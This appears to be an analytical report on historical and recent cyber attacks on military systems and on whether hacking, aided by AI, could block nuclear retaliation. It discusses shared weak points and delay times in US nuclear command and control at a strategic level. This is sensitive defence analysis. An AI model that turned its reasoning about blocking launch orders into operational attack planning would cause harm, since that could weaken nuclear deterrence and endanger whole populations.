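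Iran lost about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz to Stuxnet but recovered within months. UN inspectors watched through their cameras as hundreds of new centrifuges arrived. Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that production over the year was steady or even slightly up. Albright and colleagues concluded in a later report, quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. They thought the loss might still hurt Iran, because it perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges and had already used up about 11,000.

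Even this modest result is uncertain. Nobody has published how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* points out that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

### The Viasat modems

The attack on Viasat in 2022 seems to have needed much less work. Viasat is a US company whose KA-SAT satellite provided internet access across Europe, including to some Ukrainian military and police units. On the evening before Russia's invasion, an intruder tried to log in to the gateway that administrators used to reach the network's control servers. The first attempts failed, but a few hours later the intruder found a login that worked, according to CyberScoop, a cyber security news site. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that Western governments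 blamed Russia.

At about 5 a.m. in Kyiv on 24 February, as the invasion began, malicious traffic started to flood Viasat's KA-SAT network. The intruder also sent commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, which overwrote part of their memory so they could no longer connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* describes these as legitimate management commands, so the intruder was using the network's own tools. The scholar Thomas Rid said the attack had "required less preparation than assumed". Somebody must still have studied the network and written the malicious software beforehand, and nobody has said publicly how long that took.

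Viasat says the network was fully stable again within several days. The modems took longer to restore because restarting them did not help. An NSA official told Reuters that the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut the remote connection to some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept turning.

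The Viasat hack probably had little effect on the fighting, though people still argue about it. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, spoke of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Journalists took this to mean that the army had lost contact with its units. Months later, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army relied mainly on land lines and used satellites only as a backup, so commanders could still coordinate their forces. Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, which carries the interview, also includes the objection that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have had only satellite links if Russia was jamming their radios.

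Zhora had a reason to play down the damage, since Ukraine was still at war. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to be severe, and EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also lists the impact on the army and police as limited. A Ukrainian tank commander described communications as "completely paralyzed" at times during the war, but the cause was radio jamming, which does not depend on software flaws.

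### Air defences in Iran and Venezuela

The clearest public case of a cyber attack affecting a weapon system in battle dates from June 2025, when US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) reported that US Cyber Command had helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft. Officials said its operators attacked a single point on a connected military network, possibly a router or a server, which they had found with intelligence from the NSA. They therefore did not have to break into the systems at the fortified sites.

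The aircraft hit all three sites in under half an hour, so the disruption did not need to last long. The officials did not say how long it lasted or how long the preparation took. They were anonymous and on the attacking side, and nobody has said how many missiles Iran would have fired without the disruption.

The US raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, which captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is harder to interpret. President Trump said that "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off the city's lights. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) cites former officials who said the outage looked like a military cyber operation. Officials later told the *New York Times* that US hackers had cut the power, restored it within minutes for most residents, and interfered with air-defence radars. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s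 Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* repeats that account and adds that some districts near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* says that outage lasted three days.

Bullets and explosives probably account for the longer outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of bullet holes, burning equipment and oil leaks at at least three substations. Experts who watched the videos thought this damage could explain the blackout without any hacking. A Venezuelan systems engineer told CyberScoop the power came back within minutes in a very few areas and after a couple of hours in others. That pattern fits a brief cyber attack followed by physical damage but does not prove there was one.

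Caracas was also an easy target. Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, considered its power network old and poorly defended, yet he estimated that planners had taken months to find cyber targets and only days to choose what to shoot at. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the air defences may have been in bad repair too. It concludes that the mission depended on disabling them, which jamming or bombs could have done with or without a power cut. The defenders still hit one of the US helicopters, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026).

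In 2019, after President Trump called off an air strike on Iran, US Cyber Command reportedly used a cyber attack alone to take the computers of Iranian missile launchers offline. RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence* infers that this took extensive reconnaissance, because such computers can probably be reached only in person or through a supplier. No battle followed, so the public cannot tell whether the launchers would have failed when Iran needed them.

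### The first hours of the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. According to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". This would be the best example so far of hackers disabling a large military if it were literally true for any length of time, but Caine gave no details and Iran responded a good deal.

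By 1 April Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at US bases in five countries, according to Scanlon's *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026). The war was still going on in November, when Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026) quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on how Iran's own hackers were becoming more aggressive. Iran's forces either recovered from any damage the opening attack did to their communications or found ways to fight without them.

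The best-documented contribution of hacking was to help kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war. According to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), Israel had spent years gathering intelligence on Tehran and was watching through nearly all of the city's traffic cameras. It used the cameras and its access to mobile phone networks to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials, then disrupted phones near the compound so that his bodyguards could not receive a warning. Human sources also helped to locate Khamenei, and an air strike killed him.

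Uren argues that this advantage lasted only a few hours. Once bombs were falling, Iran's leaders abandoned their usual routines and moved to bunkers, so Israel learned less from the cameras. After about four hours, Iran also shut down the internet across the country. It usually does this when it fears unrest, so the shutdown may not have been a response to the hacking, but it would still have cut off some of the hackers' access. However, according to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Caine described cyber and space effects continuing through the first 57 hours, so four hours is not a firm limit.

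### Intruders who took data or waited

The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon spent much of 2024 inside the network of one US state's Army National Guard, a part-time force that the president can call up. A Department of Homeland Security memo from June 2025 said the group had copied network diagrams, administrators' passwords and traffic with Guard units in every other state. There is no public sign that the group stopped any systems from working, but the stolen material would help in planning a later attack.

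The intrusions by Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, look more like deliberate preparation for disruption. US security agencies warned in February 2024 that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Its victims included organisations on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases that need civilian power and water. The agencies inferred, plausibly, that the group was positioning itself to cause disruption in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for spying.

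Less is known about the intrusion into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Stone and Satter (2026) reported it on 27 November in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. The platform holds software and data for operations, personnel, logistics and maintenance. It dates from 2017, so it is hardly a legacy system. Staff discovered the breach during upgrade work, and one source told Reuters that the hackers had used a software flaw. The attacker's identity, the extent of the breach and whether any data left the platform are not public.

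The Cloud One breach has also stalled software updates and the transfer of applications to the platform, according to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026). An intruder who damages nothing can therefore still leave other systems unpatched for longer, because their owners have to stop and check what they can trust.

### How long the effects lasted

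| Attack | Preparation | Duration of the effect | Physical attack at the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet at Natanz | About four years before the main damage | Months | No |
| Iranian missile launchers, 2019 | Unknown, probably long | Unknown | No |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Unknown, but the final break-in took hours | Days for the network, longer for many modems | Yes |
| Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, but the strikes took under half an hour | Yes |
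| Power and radars in Caracas, January 2026 | Probably months | Minutes for power cuts blamed on hacking, unknown for radars | Yes |
| Communications and sensors in Iran, February 2026 | Years for Israel's access, otherwise unknown | Unclear, perhaps hours to days | Yes |

Most of the disruption was local or brief, and most of it accompanied a physical attack. No publicly known cyber attack has disabled a major armed force by itself. The two attacks in the table that came without a physical attack hit one fuel plant and one set of launchers.

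A brief disruption can be enough for a raid, but in these cases the attacker had to follow up with bombs or soldiers before the defender recovered. The evidence best supports the conclusion that hacking makes a physical attack safer and better informed. Lindsay, who studied Stuxnet, similarly concluded that cyber capabilities "can marginally enhance the power of stronger over weaker actors". The United States was far stronger than Venezuela or Iran before the cyber attacks.

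The cases are weaker evidence of what a purely cyber campaign could do, because hardly anyone has tried to win with one. RUSI's commentary on Caracas notes that bombing infrastructure gives a more certain result than hacking it. A state already sending bombers has little reason to rely on hackers for anything a bomb can do, so hacking may have played a small part partly because the attackers chose not to rely on it.

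Slow military procurement also played a smaller part in these cases than one might expect. The intruder reached Viasat's modems through a badly configured gateway, and Cloud One is fairly new. The clearest example of neglected old equipment is Caracas's civilian power grid. Slow procurement might have mattered more if the Viasat attack had hit military radios. Viasat could ship tens of thousands of replacement modems because they were consumer products, but an army with custom-built radios might wait months or years for that many replacements.

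### Why the next war could be different

Every disruption in the table happened before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An attacker with strong AI would be less limited by a shortage of experts, which would make the clearest difference in attacks on backups. Ukraine's army lost a satellite service but still had land lines and mobile phones. An attacker with enough capacity might have prepared attacks on all three.

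AI would have made much less difference in some of these cases. The Viasat intruder got in with a working login and did not need a new exploit. Israel's knowledge of Khamenei's movements came from years of surveillance. A model could help sort through the results, but it could not have started the surveillance earlier. Iran has kept fighting for months since the new models appeared. This is only weak evidence that AI has not made cyber attack decisive, because the public does not know whether the United States has used its best models against Iranian forces, and the strongest ones date from the autumn.

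Successes may also be secret. US officials have only recently begun to claim credit for cyber attacks during military operations, and the role of hackers in the June 2025 strikes stayed largely hidden for more than half a year. Other such cases probably exist, but secrecy hides failures as well. A government could conceal that sabotage had ruined some of its missiles in peacetime, but it could hardly conceal that its air force was unable to fly during a war, because the enemy and others with satellites would notice.

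The objection about access held in reserve is stronger. If China can cut the power to US bases, it has every reason to save that ability for a war over something as important as Taiwan, and no such war has taken place. Easy victories over weaker states also do not show what would happen between strong ones. Erica Lonergan, a researcher on cyber conflict, told The Record that she "would not generalize from these cases" to a conflict with an adversary like China. China would be harder to blind than Venezuela and could do far more damage in return.

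Israel's attack on Tehran is the closest thing to a test of cyber access saved for use in a war. Israel had years to prepare, chose when to attack and had overwhelming air power to exploit what it learned. It killed Iran's leader within hours, but the war was still going on more than eight months later. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the result would also depend on whether the attack could prevent retaliation.

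## Nuclear command and control: old systems, their replacement, and whether an attack could block retaliation

A nuclear-armed state that has lost its power grid, its radars and much of its air force can still threaten to destroy the attacker's cities. The threat depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Some weapons have to survive, and their crews have to receive an order to fire. An attacker who cannot find every submarine might still hope to keep that order from reaching the crews. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, observes that much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and argues that weaknesses in command systems undermine this assumption.

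### From a warning to a launch

The United States has built its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system piece by piece since the 1950s. The system must deliver every genuine launch order and never allow an unauthorised launch. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement.

Land-based missiles fired from Russia or China would reach the United States in less than about 30 minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of their engines within minutes of liftoff, and radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would then track them. Before the warning system reports an attack to the president, it draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared sensors and radar, according to the Congressional Research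 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Using two kinds of sensor makes a false alarm hard to fake. A hacker who added fake missiles to the satellite data would also have to add matching ones to the radar data, at the right places and times. To hide a real attack, the hacker would have to blind both kinds of sensor. But corrupting only one could still create doubt. If the satellites detected a launch and the radars showed nothing, officers would have only minutes to work out which was wrong. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack these warning systems outright, but expects that an attacker could use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them.

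The next steps are a conference and an order. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* describes a conference that gives the president and senior advisers the information they need to assess the attack and choose a response. The main command centre is in the Pentagon. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, has another in Nebraska. If an attack destroyed the ground centres, the president or a successor could use the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that is always ready to take off within minutes.

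The president's decision goes out as an emergency action message, which carries proof that it is genuine. It can travel by land line, undersea cable, satellite or aircraft. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can launch Minuteman III missiles if their launch centres have stopped working. Bomber, submarine and missile silo crews check the message before acting on it. The system must keep working after the first launch, because the president may need to direct the surviving forces or tell them to stop.

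### How old the equipment is

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the US nuclear command and control system comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told Congress on behalf of the Air Force that there were "over 150", of which the Air Force manages about three quarters. The figures presumably differ because the systems were counted differently. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising the whole command and control system would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

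Age may be the biggest single strain on nuclear command and control equipment, according to *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026). Edelman, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US defence think tank. The table gives the age of four main parts and the plans to replace them.

| Part | Job | In service since | Planned replacement |
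|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS satellites | Detect missile launches by their heat | 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR satellites, with first launches planned for 2026 and, for polar orbits, 2028 |
| AEHF satellites | Carry orders and conferences in a nuclear war | 2010 (first launch) | Evolved Strategic SATCOM, first capability by 2032 |
| E-4B aircraft | Flying command centre for the president | 1970s | E-4C, mid to late 2030s |
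| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines and can launch Minuteman III | 1989, upgraded in 1998 | E-130J for the submarine relay (late 2020s), and a separate Air Force programme for the rest, still in early planning |

The satellites are much newer than the aircraft, so not all of the system dates from the Cold War. But new satellites help only once the equipment on the ground can use them. The first AEHF satellite was launched in 2010, and in February 2024 the head of STRATCOM said the command-post terminals were still "nearing fully-fielded status". The Pentagon completed the switch from Milstar, the previous satellite network, in 2025, about 15 years after the first AEHF launch.

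The E-6B could be the hardest part to replace on time. The Navy's E-130J, which Cortino and Murphy expect in the late 2020s, will take over only the relay to submarines. In November 2025 the Pentagon gave the Air Force the job of replacing the E-6B's other role, as an airborne command post that can launch missiles. If 2026 is taken as the start of that programme and it lasts the average of just over twelve years, it will deliver in about 2038. The E-6B's extended service life ends in fiscal 2038, which would leave no margin for delay.

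Late planning is an old problem in nuclear command and control. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) found that the Air Force had improved its oversight of the equipment but had not yet focused on long-term needs, and that four programmes had compressed schedules. A year later the Secretary of Defense made the head of STRATCOM responsible for the whole system, partly because nobody had been responsible for all of it before. Edelman's history of the Cold War shows that leaders became interested in command systems after a scare and lost interest when the danger seemed to recede, although most programmes need support for longer than that interest lasts.

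### Whether age is a protection

The system that sends launch messages across the US nuclear forces used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019. Some people reasonably find this reassuring, because a machine with little software and no internet connection gives a remote attacker very little to exploit. Edelman accepts that some old technology is much less vulnerable to network attack than its successors, though he considers this an unintended benefit.

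The warheads provide some support for this view. According to a 2023 GAO review, officials at the agency that builds them had concluded that current warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because of their age. Newer warheads, due by the end of the decade, may contain more (Edwards 2023, *GAO Assesses NNSA's Efforts to Mitigate Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons*). The officials based their conclusion on preliminary reviews, and the agency had not finished its inventory of the technology in its weapons. The conclusion also covers only warheads, which need to communicate far less than a command system does.

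Isolation and simplicity are probably the main protections for old nuclear command systems, and neither depends on age. Engineers could build a simple, isolated radio today, and plenty of old equipment has lost both qualities because someone later connected it to other systems. Age itself protects a system only through obscurity, and AI has weakened that protection. An attacker would still need a copy of the code, and copies of the code for nuclear systems are presumably among the best guarded.

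The drawback of old equipment is that it may not work when the president needs it. In 2019 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces told Congress that parts of the command system suffered from material shortages and a shrinking number of manufacturers. Some of the original drawings for the Minuteman III missile are no longer available, and the people who know the equipment best retire. These problems can benefit an enemy even without a cyber attack, because a worn-out receiver can also keep a message from getting through.

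A small fleet makes the danger worse. In 2019 two E-6Bs had serious accidents, one of them a bird strike. Edelman blames decades of putting efficiency first, which saves money by removing spare capacity but can create single points of failure. Losing one aircraft to a bird is tolerable in peacetime, but in a war it could coincide with an attack on the satellites.

Replacement will bring new risks. Cortino and Murphy warn that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications to internet-like networks and digital services that may not have been tested under all the conditions of a nuclear war. Defence officials have also discussed closer links between nuclear and conventional command systems, and the Pentagon wants to use commercial systems. Both changes would give an attacker more ways into nuclear command systems.

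There are good reasons to modernise anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) concludes that moving from analogue to digital equipment can make the system faster and more resilient, but also creates new vulnerabilities. A digital network can route messages around a damaged station, and engineers can patch its software if the owner acts quickly enough. The E-4C will have a modular design meant to allow quick upgrades. Gebara told Congress that the Air Force was adding cyber protections to the new digital equipment, but gave no details that would let outsiders judge them.

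Old, isolated equipment is a good defence against a remote attacker who wants to cause an unauthorised launch, but it seems less certain to deliver a genuine order, which is the requirement that matters most for retaliation. The risk may be highest during the changeover, when old and new equipment have to exchange messages and engineers need to understand both.

### The reviews Congress has ordered

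US law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyber attack, but the results are not public. The defence act for fiscal 2024 also requires a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", which means defending the system against the threats it actually faces instead of working through a general list of protections.

Congress also ordered the Failsafe Review, an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. Its purpose included preventing cyber attacks and other dangers from leading to unauthorised or accidental use, which puts more weight on preventing such use than on ensuring that weapons always work when ordered. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state, because older ones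 may have assumed that testers could check a technology thoroughly and that it would then behave as designed, assumptions that do not fit AI systems well.

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of what the department has done to reduce cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) gives only the audit's aim, so the audit is not evidence that anyone has found a serious flaw. It still usefully adds to the yearly assessments, because the auditors do not run the systems they examine.

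Measuring reliability is difficult even without an attacker. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom of information law. The instruction treats NC3 as something testers can measure and score. Hayes argues that its methods may give commanders false confidence. A general problem with such scores is that equipment failures in a test are mostly accidental, while an attacker chooses what fails and when, and may cause several failures at once that would almost never coincide by accident.

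GAO's 2018 audit described how testers broke into conventional weapon systems. Nothing similar is public for NC3. Senator Warner has said that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems, but nobody has said whether those included nuclear systems. Estimates of how easily an attacker could disable NC3 therefore rest mostly on its general design.

### What an attacker would have to cut

An attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons, stopping the launch order from reaching them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed these three broad approaches in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the hardest to assess. A better AI model does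 not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, since the attacker may already know where it is and still be unable to destroy it.

Backup paths make an order harder to block. Suppose the president can send an order by five paths, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each one. If the paths fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. The order would still get through 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single path. To be 99 percent sure of blocking it, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance of cutting each path.

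The result changes sharply if the paths share a component, such as the software that prepares the message, because an attacker who disables that component does not have to cut the paths. In the table, the attacker tries the shared component first and attacks the five paths if that fails. All the probabilities are assumptions.

| Case | Chance that no order gets through |
|---|---|
| Five independent paths, each cut with a 90 percent chance | 59% |
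| Ten independent paths, each cut with a 90 percent chance | 35% |
| Five independent paths, each cut with a 50 percent chance | 3% |
| Five paths at 90 percent, plus a shared component the attacker disables half the time | 80% |
| Five paths at 90 percent, plus a shared component the attacker disables nine times in ten | 96% |

Adding five more paths lowers the attacker's chance from 59 to 35 percent, but a single shared weakness can raise it to 96 percent. Winter-Levy points out that states deliberately use separate networks, with different frequencies and software, and that some of their equipment may not be digital. This is a strong reason to doubt that one flaw would disable everything. But outsiders cannot check how separate the paths are. Two radios from different manufacturers may contain the same commercial chip or receive their encryption keys from the same office.

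Modernisation could make the paths more alike if several new systems use the same commercial software or network services. This is the best argument for keeping some old equipment, since even an outdated radio may be worth having if it fails for different reasons from the other systems.

The president may be the most important shared component, because even a perfect communications network is useless if nobody with the authority to give the order is alive. An attack aimed at the president and the designated successors, called decapitation, requires missiles or bombs, but hackers could help by delaying the warning that would let the leaders escape. Israel used the same method on a small scale in February 2026, when it disrupted phones near Iran's supreme leader.

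### How long the order has to be blocked

An attack on communications may need to last anywhere from half an hour to months, depending on the weapon. Missiles in silos and bombers at their bases cannot hide. If the attacker's warheads are already on the way, delaying the order to launch by 30 minutes may be enough for these weapons to be destroyed on the ground. According to Pimpale, a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, so for some targets an even shorter delay would be enough. But Pimpale also notes that silos react fastest and that their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

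Submarines at sea can stay submerged for months, and the attacker does not know where they are. Even if every communication path to them failed on the first day, a crew would need only one later message. If the defender had a 10 percent chance each day of restoring at least one path, the chance that the submarines would still be cut off after 30 days would be about 4 percent. If slow repair reduced the daily chance to 2 percent, the chance that they would still be cut off would be about 55 percent.

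The daily figures are invented, but they show where slow repair would matter most for retaliation. A military could restore contact by repairing the original flaw, or by using a spare transmitter or another aircraft. Even if it takes two years to install a patch, it may still be able to send a short message within days. It would struggle if all its transmitters had the same flaw, or if it had no spares left.

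A single US ballistic missile submarine can do enormous damage because it carries about 80 to 100 warheads, normally four or five on each of its 20 missiles. The Navy has 14 of these submarines. An attack that blocked 90 percent of the retaliation would probably still leave the attacker's country in ruins. Winter-Levy suggests something more limited, that hacking might delay the response while other forces hunt for submarines and mobile missiles. The attacker would still have to find them, and finding a quiet submarine in tens of millions of square miles of ocean depends mostly on physics and sensors.

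Cold War planners also did not expect attacks on communications to succeed completely. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* describes US studies in which the Soviet Union opened a war by striking Washington, the telephone network and the power grid. The expected result was a "ragged" US response, weaker than an undamaged force could deliver. Such an attack could save many lives on the attacker's side but still leave it with losses that no government would willingly accept.

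### Fallback procedures and advance orders

A state can also arrange for retaliation without a new order. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. Hackers cannot alter the letter because it is on paper, in a safe aboard the submarine. An attacker could try to deceive the crew about whether Britain still exists, but that might cause the launch it wanted to prevent.

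US presidents have also authorised nuclear use in advance. By the end of 1956, President Eisenhower had allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons for air defence without asking first. A second order allowed retaliation if a Soviet attack made it impossible to reach the president. Officials took nearly the rest of Eisenhower's time in office to work out the instructions, partly because they feared escalation and the reaction of allies. President Johnson reaffirmed the orders in 1964. These cases do not show what arrangements exist today, but an attacker could hardly be sure that there are none.

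Delegating launch authority to commanders in advance makes it much harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by cutting communications, but it also makes it harder to ensure that weapons are never used by accident or without authorization. More people can start a nuclear war, and a commander who loses contact because of a broken satellite may blame an attack. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study based on war games, found that vulnerabilities in command systems encouraged delegation or automation, which raises the risk of accidental use. A state that is slow to repair its command systems might therefore choose delegation or automation as a quicker but more dangerous remedy.

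### Whether specialists think it could be done

Edelman is among the most worried. He writes that decapitation, "however slight" its chance, is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively, and that Russia and China are developing weapons that could make it possible. His main examples are anti-satellite missiles, a possible Russian nuclear weapon in space, and a weapon that China tested in 2021 that could reach the United States from orbit. The study is good evidence that NC3 faces several dangers at once, but it is weak evidence that hacking alone could disable it, because computer attacks play a smaller part in his argument. Edelman acknowledges that James Acton, a specialist on nuclear command at the Carnegie Endowment, is "much more sanguine" and considers the threat manageable.

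Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whose view is closer to Acton's, give three reasons why an attack on command networks would be difficult even with strong AI. The networks are probably among the best protected that a state has. The attacker would need to stay inside them for a long time, and discovery could lead to retaliation. Finally, a rehearsal on the real target might look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to rely on a model of a very secret system.

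Jon Lindsay, a scholar who studied Stuxnet, reached a similar judgement earlier in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*. He argues that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's NC3, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". AI has since helped attackers find flaws far more than it has helped them gain access, so Lindsay's main objection still stands.

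These arguments are strongest against a plan to block all retaliation. They are weaker against an attack that only delays a warning or makes officers doubt their screens, since that does not require control of every path. They also assume that the defender has kept its paths separate and protected its networks well. The Pentagon's record with ordinary weapons gives some reason to doubt that the networks are well protected, though nuclear systems probably receive more care.

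### Secret attacks and misread intrusions

An attempt to hack nuclear command systems could cause a war even if it had little chance of blocking retaliation. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that people usually exaggerate the danger of cyber war, but treats this as an exception. It describes cyber operations as "better used than threatened", while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. A state can parade its missiles to make a rival cautious, but it cannot do the same by revealing that it has broken into the rival's command network, because the rival would then close the hole.

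In a crisis, a state that has secretly gained the ability to disrupt its rival's launch orders may feel safe enough to stand firm. The rival, unaware of the intrusion, may trust its deterrent and stand firm as well. If both had known the truth, one of them might have backed down. The danger is greater if the first state's confidence is misplaced, because it may go to war and discover that the orders still get through. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* likewise found that the greater danger came from overconfidence in cyber exploits, which encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively.

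War games show how people behave when little is at stake, so the finding doesn't reliably predict what real leaders would do. A president who was told that a hack would disable an enemy's missiles might ask harder questions than a player would. But advisers who had spent years on a secret operation might find it hard to admit how little they knew about whether it would work.

Spying on a warning network could also be mistaken for preparation for an attack, because stealing plans from the network begins in much the same way as sabotaging it. In both cases, the intruder gains access, maps the network and tries to stay hidden. The victim may find the intruder's software without knowing what it is for, and the intruder may be able to replace it later with something more harmful. Investigators can take weeks to examine the software in peacetime, but in a crisis, leaders might assume that the intruder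 was preparing a first strike and put their forces on alert, or even fire before they lost the ability to do so.

The risk is higher when the same system serves nuclear and conventional forces. AEHF satellites serve both, and some warning radars are also used for missile defence. Acton warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten such shared systems. Suppose China attacked AEHF's ground equipment during a war over Taiwan, solely to stop US ships and aircraft from communicating. The attack would also weaken the US ability to send nuclear orders, and Washington could not be sure that this effect was unintended. His *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) concludes that cyber warfare makes a conventional war more likely to lead to nuclear use by mistake.

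A state can try to deter attacks on its command systems by threatening severe punishment. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy threatened to consider nuclear use in response to such an attack. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called this the "wrong solution" to the right problem. The threat may deter a deliberate attack, but it does little to stop an attacker who does not realise that the system has a nuclear role. It could also make an innocent misunderstanding far more dangerous.

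Slow repair also adds to this danger, but has received less attention. A military that needs months to inspect and restore its software has to go through the crisis without knowing whether the intruder is still there or whether it can trust its warning screens. The attacker may have wanted only to read messages, and may not realise how alarming the intrusion has become.

AI inside the command systems could help or harm. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are taking a "back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, though the Pentagon is using AI to help protect NC3 from cyber attack. They welcome the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but consider it only a first step. Human control also gives less protection if the information is false, because a president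 who makes every decision personally could still respond to a nonexistent attack reported in a corrupted assessment.

### What is known about Britain, Russia and China

American evidence is a poor guide to other countries. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) found that the command systems of the nine nuclear-armed states differ both technically and in how governments run them. An attacker who had learned how to disrupt one country's system might have to start almost from scratch on another's. The report drew on a workshop of fifty specialists, who thought that the way these systems would interact in a crisis was poorly understood.

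Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons, so it has fewer kinds of force to command than the United States. The letters of last resort also provide a fallback that does not depend on any network. But Britain has few submarines, so it has less margin if one develops a fault. Little useful detail is public about the age and condition of the computers on board.

Russia can launch nuclear missiles from submarines, bombers, silos and large trucks, and it has invested in deep underground command posts. During the Cold War it built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed the national leadership. If Perimeter still works as designed, killing Russia's leaders and cutting their communications would not reliably prevent a response, and might trigger one. Russia, which wants to look strong, claimed in 2024 to have modernised 95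 percent of its nuclear forces, but that figure does not cover command systems.

China is changing the most. It has more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 a few years ago, and has probably loaded over 100 missiles into new silos. Gebara told Congress that China was moving towards an "early-warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would fire after detecting an attack but before the warheads landed. A country that plans to absorb the first strike and retaliate later can still do so if the order arrives a day late. Firing on warning protects the silos only if satellites, radars, computers and leaders all work within minutes, which gives a hacker more opportunities to prevent a launch or trigger a mistaken one.

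## Ways to protect military systems sooner than replacement allows

The owner of a fielded system can protect it better without replacing it. Options include fixing flaws faster, further limiting what an intruder can reach, disconnecting the system from networks, and replacing its weakest components. The quickest options mostly suit office networks, which were already the easiest of the four kinds of system to change.

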